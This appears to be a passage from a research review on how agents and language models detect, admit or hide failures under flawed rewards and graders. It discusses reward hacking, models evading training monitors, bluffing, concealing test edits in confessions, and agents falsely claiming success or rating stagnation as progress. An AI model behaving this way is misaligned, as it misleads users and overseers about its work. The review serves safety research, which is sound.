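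Their method has three parts. A monitor measures how much the agent's action probabilities change between updates, how consistently it prefers the same action in a given situation, and how much its uncertainty about what to do fluctuates. Every 1,000 steps, a clustering method uses these measures to sort experiences into a stable and an unstable group. An experience's trust score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the stable group. A regulator then multiplies the experience's effect on learning by that score. It does not discard an experience permanently, so trust can recover.

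In the main test, again on HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the rewards with random values. The method raised the average return from 805 to 854 and the worst result from 383 to 634. When they corrupted rewards only in certain states, the method raised the average from 1,054 to 1,914.

The paper describes its corrupted rewards as systematically misleading, but random replacement mostly adds noise. If r is the true reward and the random values average m, the agent receives 0.7r + 0.3m on average, which ranks runs of equal length in the same order as the true reward. Corruption limited to certain states can create a real bias because it shrinks the differences between rewards in some states but not others. The large improvement under this kind of corruption is the best evidence for the method, though the reward was still partly random.

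Only one of the reinforcement-learning experiments used a reward that was consistently wrong. It reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30 percent of training, then restored the correct reward. Trust was low at first and recovered after the correction, as it should if the method detects wrong rewards. But an agent's policy usually changes quickly early in training even when its reward is correct, and trust also formed only gradually when the reward had unbiased noise. The reversal may therefore have had little to do with the low trust.

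Keeping the reward reversed until the end would be a better test. The agent would probably learn to run backwards, and its policy would then become stable. If so, all three of the monitor's measures would look good, and trust would rise even though the robot was going the wrong way.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a classifier can grow more confident even when some of its training labels are consistently wrong. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 training steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The classifier's average uncertainty still fell quickly. After they corrected the labels, its accuracy reached about 98 percent and its uncertainty stayed low. They interpret this as lasting damage from the early labels, hidden by good performance, but a classifier that is right 98 percent of the time should have low uncertainty.

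They also report that uncertainty distinguished the steps with wrong labels from the later ones with an AUROC of 0.81. A randomly chosen step with wrong labels was therefore more uncertain than a randomly chosen later step 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But all the wrong labels came first, when a classifier is usually less certain anyway because it has learned little. A comparison with a classifier trained on correct labels throughout would show how much of the 0.81 came from the wrong labels.

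Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent's learning dynamics contain information about the reliability of its feedback. This is plausible when bad feedback is erratic, or when it conflicts with good feedback from another time or place. They do not claim the method works against an adversary who adapts to it. A reward that is wrong in the same way throughout also violates the assumption, and longer monitoring would not help. The argument about two worlds with identical rewards applies to anything an agent computes from its observations and rewards, including slow averages.

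### Prediction error and curiosity as signs of being stuck

An agent can also learn to predict what it will observe next. The prediction model learns from observations, so it does not directly inherit a flaw in the task's reward. Some agents receive an extra reward for prediction errors, usually called a curiosity reward, which encourages them to explore. A designer could also use these errors to detect that an agent is stuck, since an agent that no longer meets anything unexpected may have stopped making progress.

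Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, describes a situation in which curiosity fails. An agent in a place where every action has a bad but predictable result eventually learns to predict those results. Its prediction error falls to zero, and so does the curiosity reward that should have made it try something else. Shahid compares this to learned helplessness, in which animals stop trying to escape from something unpleasant after learning that their actions make no difference.

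Shahid tested this in a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for hitting a wall, and loses 0.01 for an ordinary step. In the centre is a trap of 5 by 5 cells where every action loses 0.1, although one figure gives the penalty as 2. An episode ends at the goal or after 500 steps. Over ten runs, a standard agent and one with a curiosity reward both had success rates near zero, and once they entered the trap they stayed there for almost the whole episode. These results agree with the explanation, but Shahid did not measure the curiosity signal, so its fall to zero is still only an argument.

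The remedy is a separate network that estimates "helplessness". It takes the agent's last 50 steps as input and predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how negative the reward over a 20-step period will be. The system overrides the agent with a random move if helplessness exceeds 0.8, the agent is inside the trap and the last override was more than 10 steps ago. Shahid reports a high success rate and much faster escapes, but shows both only in graphs. The agent also succeeded in two variants of the trap that were not in its training. In one, 90 percent of actions failed, and in the other, any action sent the agent back to the start.

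The random moves may not explain the success. After an intervention, a second number, called control, rises towards 1 and then shrinks by 0.5 percent per step. The system multiplies helplessness by one minus control before comparing it with the threshold. If control reaches 1, it takes about 320 steps to fall below 0.2, and until then the product cannot exceed 0.8. That leaves time for at most two interventions in an episode. The agent already makes random moves at least a tenth of the time during training, so one or two more should make little difference.

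The detector also depends on the designer to tell it where the trap is. The new variants changed how the trap worked but kept its location and penalty, so they do not show that the detector can recognise a trap somewhere else. Because the helplessness network learns only from negative returns, it can detect that the agent is stuck only when the reward punishes being stuck. The boat in the lagoon earns positive returns, so the network's training target would stay at zero while the boat circled.

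An alarm for low prediction error might do better in the lagoon, where the targets reappear on schedule and the boat soon has nothing new to learn. But the alarm would also go off for a boat that had mastered an empty race course. In *Pokémon Red*, it could miss the failure, because the moving water, flowers and people that kept the agent in the starting town could also keep its prediction error high. A designer might therefore treat low prediction error, like a high count of repeated actions, as a reason to inspect an agent, but it does not show whether the agent is failing.

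### Detecting a fall in true reward from outside

Researchers had already tried to detect specification failures from outside the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. In five cases, more capable agents earned lower true reward, and in four of these the fall was sudden. In one task, agents controlled a car joining a motorway and were rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

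Trends in earlier agents may give no warning of such a change, so Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector is given a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. It runs the unknown policy and repeatedly compares the two policies' action probabilities in the same situation, treating larger differences as more suspicious. Unlike the self-monitoring agents, this detector has some evidence about U, because people chose the trusted policy by the designers' standard.

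The results varied considerably between tasks. Three detectors, which measured or combined the differences in different ways, had AUROCs between 45.2 and 88.9 percent over five tasks, and each scored below 60 percent on at least one. In the pandemic simulation, a detector that averaged the differences over a run scored 45.2 percent, slightly worse than guessing, while one that used the gap between the smallest and largest differences scored 88.1 percent. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and Pan and colleagues had left out the ambiguous ones. The approach also has a basic weakness, because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better.

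The later detectors in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) use more direct evidence. They compare the reward with the true objective, and raise an alarm when the ratio between them is unusual or their correlation is low. This requires measurements of the true objective, which many designers do not have. Low correlation may also be a poor warning sign, since Pan and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards usually remained strongly correlated in agents that exploited the flaw.

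Research on language models has turned to evidence beyond the model's outputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that monitoring outputs during training is not enough, because a model can exploit an easy trick, such as flattery, while changing little overall. It describes newer methods that alter outputs to see how the score changes, or examine the reward model's internal representations. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) looks for signs of reward hacking in the gradients, which describe how training would change the model. It targets models that exploit a loophole while writing reasoning that looks plausible.

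Pan and colleagues also suggested using detectors during training to remove unwanted behaviour, but warned that the agent would then learn to evade them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests monitors used during training. It measures the model's performance after training with the loophole disabled, so hiding exploits does not improve the model's score. In some setups, the share of correct answers fell to less than half its level before training, which the paper counts as hacking the monitor.

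## Experiments on language models' confidence and admissions of failure

A language model can report failure without any added module by writing "I don't know", giving its confidence as a percentage, or admitting that it broke a rule. Whether it learns to make such reports, and whether they are accurate, depends on how its graders score them.

### Why right-or-wrong grading discourages "I don't know"

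Language models often state falsehoods confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame this partly on grading. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and none by admitting ignorance, so it can only gain by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way. The tenth gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

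Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the test's designers choose. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. If a model has an 80 percent chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.2 under the first penalty and −1 under the second.

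The derivation assumes that the grader recognises wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues note that several benchmarks use language models as graders, which may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. Suppose a grader passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right passes with probability (1 + p)/2, so the model gains by answering whenever p is above 2t − 1. If the designers set t at 0.75, the effective threshold is 0.5. If they set it at 0.5, the effective threshold is 0, and the model gains from any guess that has some chance of being right.

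### When training teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how such payoffs affect a model during training. In one experiment, they trained a small model on school mathematics problems with a penalty for wrong answers. At the start, about 70 percent of the model's answers were correct, so answering earned a positive reward on average if the penalty was below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering, but with a penalty of about 9, it learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything.

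Under the threshold rule, a penalty of 9 should have made the model decline only the problems it had less than a 90 percent chance of getting right. It could probably solve some problems more reliably than that. Training seems to have taught it to treat all problems the same way instead of judging each one. This evidence comes from only three runs with one small model, so larger models may well do better.

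Bottman and Oblomkov's other experiments concern the opposite error, in which a model claims success that it cannot support. They asked models whether a program was correct. Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a model received a fixed reward, b, for answering "correct", without any check. It received a reward of r for answering "buggy", but only if it also gave an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, the average reward for answering honestly about a buggy program is pr, and the reward for calling it correct is b. Training should therefore preserve honest answers if pr is greater than b.

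As predicted, no run with pr above b ended in collapse across seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and the mathematics problems. The prediction failed for some runs slightly below the threshold, which stayed honest because training improved the models' evidence and so raised p. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the nine runs with the checker stayed honest, while all nine with the lottery collapsed.

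Increasing the reward for admissions of failure does not always help. When pr was three times b, two code models learned to report bugs that did not exist. They judged only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs to be correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training.

A model that has learned to bluff may still represent the truth internally. Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles that asked whether a goal followed from some facts and rules. Before training models on these puzzles, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to separate puzzles where the goal followed from those where it did not. In ten models that later collapsed into bluffing, the unchanged probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

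But the scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff the probe labelled 55 to 98 percent of the unprovable puzzles as provable, matching the models' bluffs. A developer who used the probe as an alarm would have missed most of the failures in many of these models. Resetting the cutoff would fix this, but that requires some puzzles with known answers.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training on right-or-wrong rewards also tends to make models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised one model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on questions it got wrong. The reward did not depend on confidence, so it did not discourage overconfidence.

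Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the reward depend on confidence. Their model gives an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from p gives an expected reward of

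p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model does best by reporting q = p. It then earns p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training rewarded only accurate confidence, the model could give a deliberately wrong answer, report zero confidence, and score perfectly. Not every rule that rewards honest probabilities can replace the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct, reported with 50 percent confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

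Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The last column in the table averages over six other question sets not used in training.

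| Method | Right answers on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On mathematics problems, the new reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty without the new reward helped much less, leaving an error of 0.34 on HotpotQA. Even with the new reward, the error on unfamiliar tasks was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

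Good calibration is also not enough to detect failures. A model that reported 62 percent confidence in every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but its reports would not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The trained model did this better, with an AUROC of 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5.

Other papers describe problems with this kind of training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing calibration methods made its model better calibrated but less accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it states during training. A model that nearly always reports 95 percent will rarely get the chance to learn that 40 percent would have earned a higher reward.

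### Calibration to the grader

In the formula above, p is really the probability that the grader passes the answer. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are right, and the grader passes all of these and half of the wrong ones. The pass rate is 60 + 20 = 80 percent. If the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training will lead it to report 80 percent confidence. Reporting the true figure of 60 percent would lower its average reward by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 per answer. A calibration test that used the same grader would show no error.

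If designers knew that exactly half of all wrong answers pass, they could correct for this by converting each reported q to 2q − 1, which turns 80 percent back into 60. But the correction would fail if the model learned to recognise which wrong answers pass. Out of 100 answers, it would then report complete confidence in 80, of which 60 are right and 20 are wrong, and no confidence in the other 20. Its reports would predict the grader's verdicts perfectly, but a quarter of the answers it reports with complete confidence would be wrong, and no rescaling could separate them from the right ones.

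The reward would also affect which answers the model gives. If an honest solution has a 70 percent chance of passing and a trick has a 95 percent chance, the honest solution gets an average reward of about 0.49 and the trick about 0.90. The model would learn to use the trick and to report 95 percent confidence in it.

The share of wrong answers that pass is invented here, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites systematic errors in the automatic checkers used for mathematics, which pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. Passing wrong answers probably had little effect on the HotpotQA results, because Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. Their grader was more likely to reject a differently worded right answer than to pass a wrong one. The risk of passing wrong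 answers is greater where no reference answer exists.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training with a fixed but imperfect grader. It shows that developers generally cannot detect the wrong answers the grader accepts from what they can observe during such training. The paper proposes adding audits, which give separate feedback on whether answers are correct. In experiments with small learning problems and a language model, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers. This agrees with the argument about two worlds with identical rewards, since audit results would differ between them.

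*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes calibrating the grader, so that about 80 percent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, and keeping it calibrated as the model changes. A model trained to predict such a grader's scores would not be overconfident on average. But calibrating the grader requires a set of answers whose correctness someone has checked by other means, and developers would need to keep adding to that set as the model learned to give new kinds of answers.

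### Confessions

A model might know that it has cheated but conceal it, because admitting it would reduce its reward. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) addresses this by rewarding the admission separately from the task. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the method, the model gives its main answer and then writes a confession, which is rewarded for its honesty regardless of how well the model did the task.

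Suppose a coding agent makes its program pass by editing the tests, and earns 10 points. If it lost those points by admitting the edit, it would do better to hide it. If the confession is rewarded separately, the agent keeps the 10 points whatever it confesses, and an honest confession earns it more. Separate rewards remove the reason to lie, but they don't give the agent any reason to stop editing tests.

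*Split Personality Training* reports a low false-negative rate for confessions, meaning the trained models seldom failed to admit misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but testers can calculate this rate only for misbehaviour they have identified themselves, so it excludes failures they overlooked.

Rewarding honesty also requires a grader to decide whether a confession is true. A weak grader may be enough if the confession includes where to look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grader finds the edited tests on its own 30 percent of the time, but can confirm the edit 90 percent of the time when the confession names the file. It rewards an admission that it can confirm and a denial that it cannot disprove. Admitting the edit then earns the reward 90 percent of the time and denying it 70 percent, so the agent learns to confess. If the confession is too vague to help the grader, admitting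 earns the reward only 30 percent of the time, and the agent learns to deny. Bottman and Oblomkov used the same advantage by requiring a failing input along with the answer "buggy".

Confessions can therefore break the circularity for faults that the grader would recognise once it saw them, but not when the grader has the wrong standard. Suppose a language model played CoastRunners and confessed that it had circled in the lagoon instead of racing. A grader that judged success by the score would mark the confession as false, and training would then teach the model to stop admitting this.

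*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and examined 681 runs that involved reward hacking. In 404 of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in its own text, but in 291 of those 404 it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. Such an agent could honestly describe what it did without reporting a failure.

A model may also learn to confess whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. These beliefs had little effect on how often the model broke promises or falsified reports early in reinforcement learning, but a much larger effect later. The experiment did not test confessions, but it suggests that a separate reward for honesty works only while the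 model believes that the grader rewards honesty. A grader might look for further evidence in the model's written reasoning, but Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that training on a misspecified reward makes this reasoning less informative about reward hacking.

Developers can avoid part of the grading problem by training models to admit false replies to questions with known answers. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models on short factual exchanges in which the user asks whether the model's first reply was truthful. For example, a model that correctly named necrosis as the death of cells through injury or disease is trained to say yes, and one that answered "apoptosis" is trained to admit that it was not telling the truth. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained this way also became more likely to admit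 hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

This result matters because the training labels came from known facts rather than from the reward that the hidden objective served. Honesty learned on easy questions may carry over to failures that no grader can check. But a model can only admit failures it recognises, so honesty alone will not lead it to report a failure if it has learned to regard a high score as success.

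*Split Personality Training* keeps the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the model does its main task. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the model does that task, whereas OpenAI's method trains the same weights for both. Even with separate weights, the reporter still needs examples of what counts as a failure.

### Agents that answer against their own beliefs

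An agent may also recognise that it isn't finished and stop anyway. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies this in tasks where an agent gathers evidence before answering. In one task, the agent must find a red cylinder under one of four cups. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, it should lift another, because the cylinder could still be under cup 2 or 4.

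Sin and colleagues had three untrained models list, before each action, the answers that were still possible. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had listed more than one answer, it gave an answer anyway 3 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

A reward for the final outcome doesn't discourage this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer that the evidence supports. Across three models and three benchmarks, training on outcomes lowered answer accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO, two common training algorithms. A drop of 27 points in a single setting accounts for more than half of the PPO average. The agents in these runs did not write down their beliefs, so the results don't show whether their beliefs also got worse.

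The remedy uses the simulator in which the agents train. The simulator contains the rules of the task, so at each turn it can compute exactly which answers are still consistent with the agent's observations and how probable each is. The reward compares the agent's action with what a planner would do given these exact probabilities. In the cup example, lifting cup 2 earns a reward of about 0, while naming cup 4 earns −7.42 even if the cylinder is there.

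This training raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 points over the untrained models. The agents mainly learned to act on doubts they could already express. They now gave an answer on only 0.1 to 2.2 percent of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list named several possibilities. But the lists did not become consistently more accurate. On the games used for training, the share of exactly correct lists changed by between −5.8 and +12.5 points, depending on the model, and on one unfamiliar benchmark it fell for all three models.

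The reward did not depend on the lists. Adding a reward for accurate lists did not improve accuracy, and it made one model rely on them too readily. When its list named a single answer although the evidence still allowed several, the model gave an answer 95 percent of the time with the extra reward and 44 percent without it.

This approach avoids the flawed-grader problem because its standard comes from the rules of the task, not from whether a guess happened to succeed. Designers must therefore know the rules and be able to list the possible answers, which they often cannot do for real work. However, the training carried over to simulated kitchen tasks where the exact probabilities were not available, raising accuracy by 14 to 33 points, so designers may not need an exact standard for every task an agent will face.

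The trained agents still could not tell when they were stuck. In Minesweeper, where most of their moves revealed little useful information, they often kept going until the episode ended. One model gave no answer in 81 episodes, and in 44 of those its last ten turns had added no evidence. This is probably because the reward penalised a premature answer heavily but a useless step only slightly.

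## Experiments on who judges an agent's progress

Many language-model agents now work in loops in which the agent makes a change, a judge decides whether it helped, and the next round builds on the result. If the judge mistakes activity for progress, the loop can run for weeks and achieve nothing while its records show steady improvement. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much the judge matters by keeping the agent the same and changing only what the judge could see.

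### One agent under three judges

The agent's task was to edit a signup site to get more visitors to sign up. It could change the landing page, the steps a visitor went through and the marketing text. A program simulated the visitors. It measured four features of the site: whether it had a clear call to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. It used these to calculate a probability of signing up, then counted the signups in a fixed group of users. It reused the same random numbers in every round of a run, so chance could not make a bad change look good.

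The agent could not reach the simulator, which ran on a separate network. Park and Choi checked this before each run by placing a secret string on the simulator's network and confirming that the agent could not fetch it. They also searched the agent's output and files for the string in every round and never found it.

Each round, the agent proposed a change and one of three judges accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live. Rejected ones were undone, and the agent received the judge's reasons. The judges were:

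- **Self-report.** This judge accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why the edit should help.
- **A stronger model.** It read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts, but not the signup counts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warned that plausible additions such as testimonials could bloat the page.
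- **The simulator.** It accepted a change only if signups rose.

Park and Choi ran the agent three times under each judge, for six rounds each time. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups did not rise in 56 percent of them. Its claims therefore carried no information, and the judge that relied on them accepted everything.

| Judge | Accepted changes that did not help | Improvements rejected | Average signups at best | Average signups at end |
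|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 0% | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 38% | 100 | 87 |
| Simulator | 0% | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The sites started with about 33 signups. The zeros in the simulator's row are true by definition, because the experiment used the same signup count to decide which changes to accept and which ones had helped. For the same reason, signups could never fall under this judge. The experiment's real findings are the error rates of the other two judges.

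The stronger model was better than self-report, since it accepted only 40 percent of the changes that did not help. But 4 of the 9 changes it accepted reduced signups, and it rejected 3 of the 8 improvements. It approved a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, and signups fell by 23. The model could have worked out from the files how much larger the page had become, but nothing it read showed how strongly page size affected the simulated users.

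Park and Choi had set a test that could have counted against their view. If a loop needed only a good enough judge, the stronger model's rate of bad acceptances should have been within 5 percentage points of the simulator's, but the gap was 44 points.

### One run, change by change

One run under self-report shows how the loop went wrong:

| Round | Change | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 33 |
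| 1 | Removed two early steps | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a clear headline and call to sign up | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added social proof, such as praise from users, above the call to sign up | 98 |
| 5 | Added an email field to the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a quotation from a named user | 91 |

Fixing the original site's obvious faults helped. Once they were gone, the agent kept applying standard marketing advice, which no longer helped. A developer who had tested the self-report judge on the first three rounds would have found no errors. The hypothetical boat detector similarly worked until the boat found the lagoon.

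The simulator might have done better partly because it showed the agent how many signups each change gained or lost. Park and Choi checked this with three more runs in which the agent saw only whether the simulator had accepted its change. These runs ended with an average of 110 signups, compared with 113 when the agent also saw the numbers. The results of individual runs overlapped, so the numbers seem to have mattered much less than the choice of which changes to keep, though three runs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

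### The simulator's own mistake

One of the improvements that the stronger model rejected was removing email verification. The simulator counted only signups, which rose by 7, so the experiment recorded the rejection as an error. The model's stated objection was that the change would only add unverified signups, which is a good reason to reject it if the business wants real customers.

The model also rejected two rewrites because it suspected that they contained broken links. Signups rose by 15 and 16, but none of the simulator's four features covers whether links work, so the increases don't rule out broken links. The 38 percent therefore measures how often the model disagreed with the simulator, and the model may have used good judgment in some of those cases.

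Here the signup count serves as the reward, while intended performance is closer to the number of people who go on to use the service. Isolating the simulator stopped the agent from faking the count but could not make signups the right thing to measure. Park and Choi acknowledge that a narrow outside metric can reproduce the original problem one level up, and they suggest using several signals or adjusting the count for quality. The stronger model's objection suggests another safeguard, having a person review any change that the metric and a model judge rate differently.

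A sceptic could also say that Park and Choi built the model judge's failure into the simulator by choosing weights that punish conventional marketing. They reply that real website experiments show the same pattern. By some reports, about two-thirds of ideas that experts find plausible either do not improve the metric or harm it. This makes the direction of the result believable, but they admit that its size depends on the weights and do not claim that 44 percent would hold elsewhere.

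### When success is visible in the work

If the model judge failed because it lacked evidence, it should succeed when it has that evidence. Park and Choi therefore gave the agent a second task with five stated requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. Every judge received the list and could check the site against it.

The stronger model now made no errors. Self-report still did badly because it never compared the agent's claims with the list, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing. In an earlier version of the experiment, which cut off part of the model's input, 17 percent of the changes the model accepted had achieved nothing. This also suggests that access to the evidence matters.

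The comparison is imperfect because the second task was also easier in other ways. The useless changes were edits such as polishing the wording after the site had met all five requirements. To reject them, the judge only had to count how many requirements the site met, whereas on the signup task it had to predict how people would react. The result shows that a model can judge well when the standard is explicit and easy to check, but it doesn't show how well a model would judge when the evidence is visible but hard to interpret.

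### How far the pilot can be trusted

Park and Choi call the study a pilot. It used one agent model, one judge model and three runs per condition, so more runs could change the order of the final signup counts. They wrote down their hypotheses and thresholds beforehand but did not finish locking the document, and they describe the results as exploratory.

Park and Choi also changed their definition of a mistaken acceptance. Their draft counted an acceptance as a mistake only if the change had exactly zero effect. On the signup task, every bad change that self-report or the stronger model accepted had reduced signups, so all three judges would have scored zero mistakes under the draft definition. The new definition also counts harmful changes, which is clearly more sensible. They disclose the revision and report both sets of numbers, but the main result depends on it.

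A real website would also be harder to judge than the simulated one. Signups arrive late and vary by chance, so a judge that accepted only measured increases would sometimes reject good changes. It would always reject necessary maintenance that leaves signups unchanged. In the simulation, an agent that saw the numbers could work out the simulator's weights over a long enough run and exploit them.

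### The deployment behind the experiment

The idea came from a real web service that had run an autonomous agent for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The agent judged its cycles from its own transcript, and a cycle passed if it produced a new way of analysing the situation. All 57 cycles it evaluated passed. Over the same period, visits, signups, payments and search indexing were zero or flat.

The agent noticed that nothing was happening, but its rules counted an analysis of the stagnation as another new analysis, so it passed and the loop continued. This is close to a pure case of the second-order problem, because the agent correctly described its failure and its standard for progress still counted that description as a success.

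The operators then changed the standard to real outcomes and had a separate process enforce it. In the next cycles, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. Park and Choi offer this only as motivation, since it is a single case with no comparison. The standard and the judge also changed at the same time, so the case cannot show which mattered. The separate process would still pass a cycle with no real-world results if the agent supplied evidence such as a code commit or a live page. An agent can produce commits that help nobody, so this part of the rule was not an outside check.

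### Other studies of model judges

An earlier experiment found a similar gap between a judge's scores and real quality in a task where all the evidence was visible. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model also judged each draft, scoring it against a written rubric and suggesting changes. Human annotators later scored the drafts with the same rubric, each seeing only one draft of any essay.

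With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and the humans thought quality fell in the last round. Human and model scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap was smaller. Nobody trained either model during the experiment, so rewriting in response to a judge's feedback was enough to produce reward hacking.

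The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended on what the judge had read. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the current draft gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. It was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers, even if one of them saw more than in the setting that produced the gap. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. Newer models may behave differently, but adding a judge that hasn't seen the earlier rounds is easy.

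*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not, which the paper calls false success. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one. The main data were 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the environment. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36 percent were false successes. The share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

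Five models then tried to tell false successes from real ones, using five different prompts. The best AUROC was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help, with a best score of 0.63. Advani found that the judges relied on confident language. They tended to rate failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

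A second test, on a set of app-based tasks called AppWorld, gives much weaker evidence for this. The best AUROC was 0.54, but every run had failed, and the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would have answered "no" each time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Simple classifiers that counted words and word pairs did better than model judges on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If staff could review 10 percent of all runs, such a classifier would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best model judge. About half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The AUROC fell to about 0.7 or below when classifiers trained on airline tasks were used on retail tasks, or the reverse. The classifiers are cheap to run as alarms, but they can't replace an outside check, because they need one to provide training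 labels based on the true state of the environment.

False successes were also rare in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. They made up only 3 percent of failures there, compared with 45 percent or more in the airline and retail tasks. Advani does not claim that the checking caused the difference, because telecom was the only domain with such a check and may differ in other ways.

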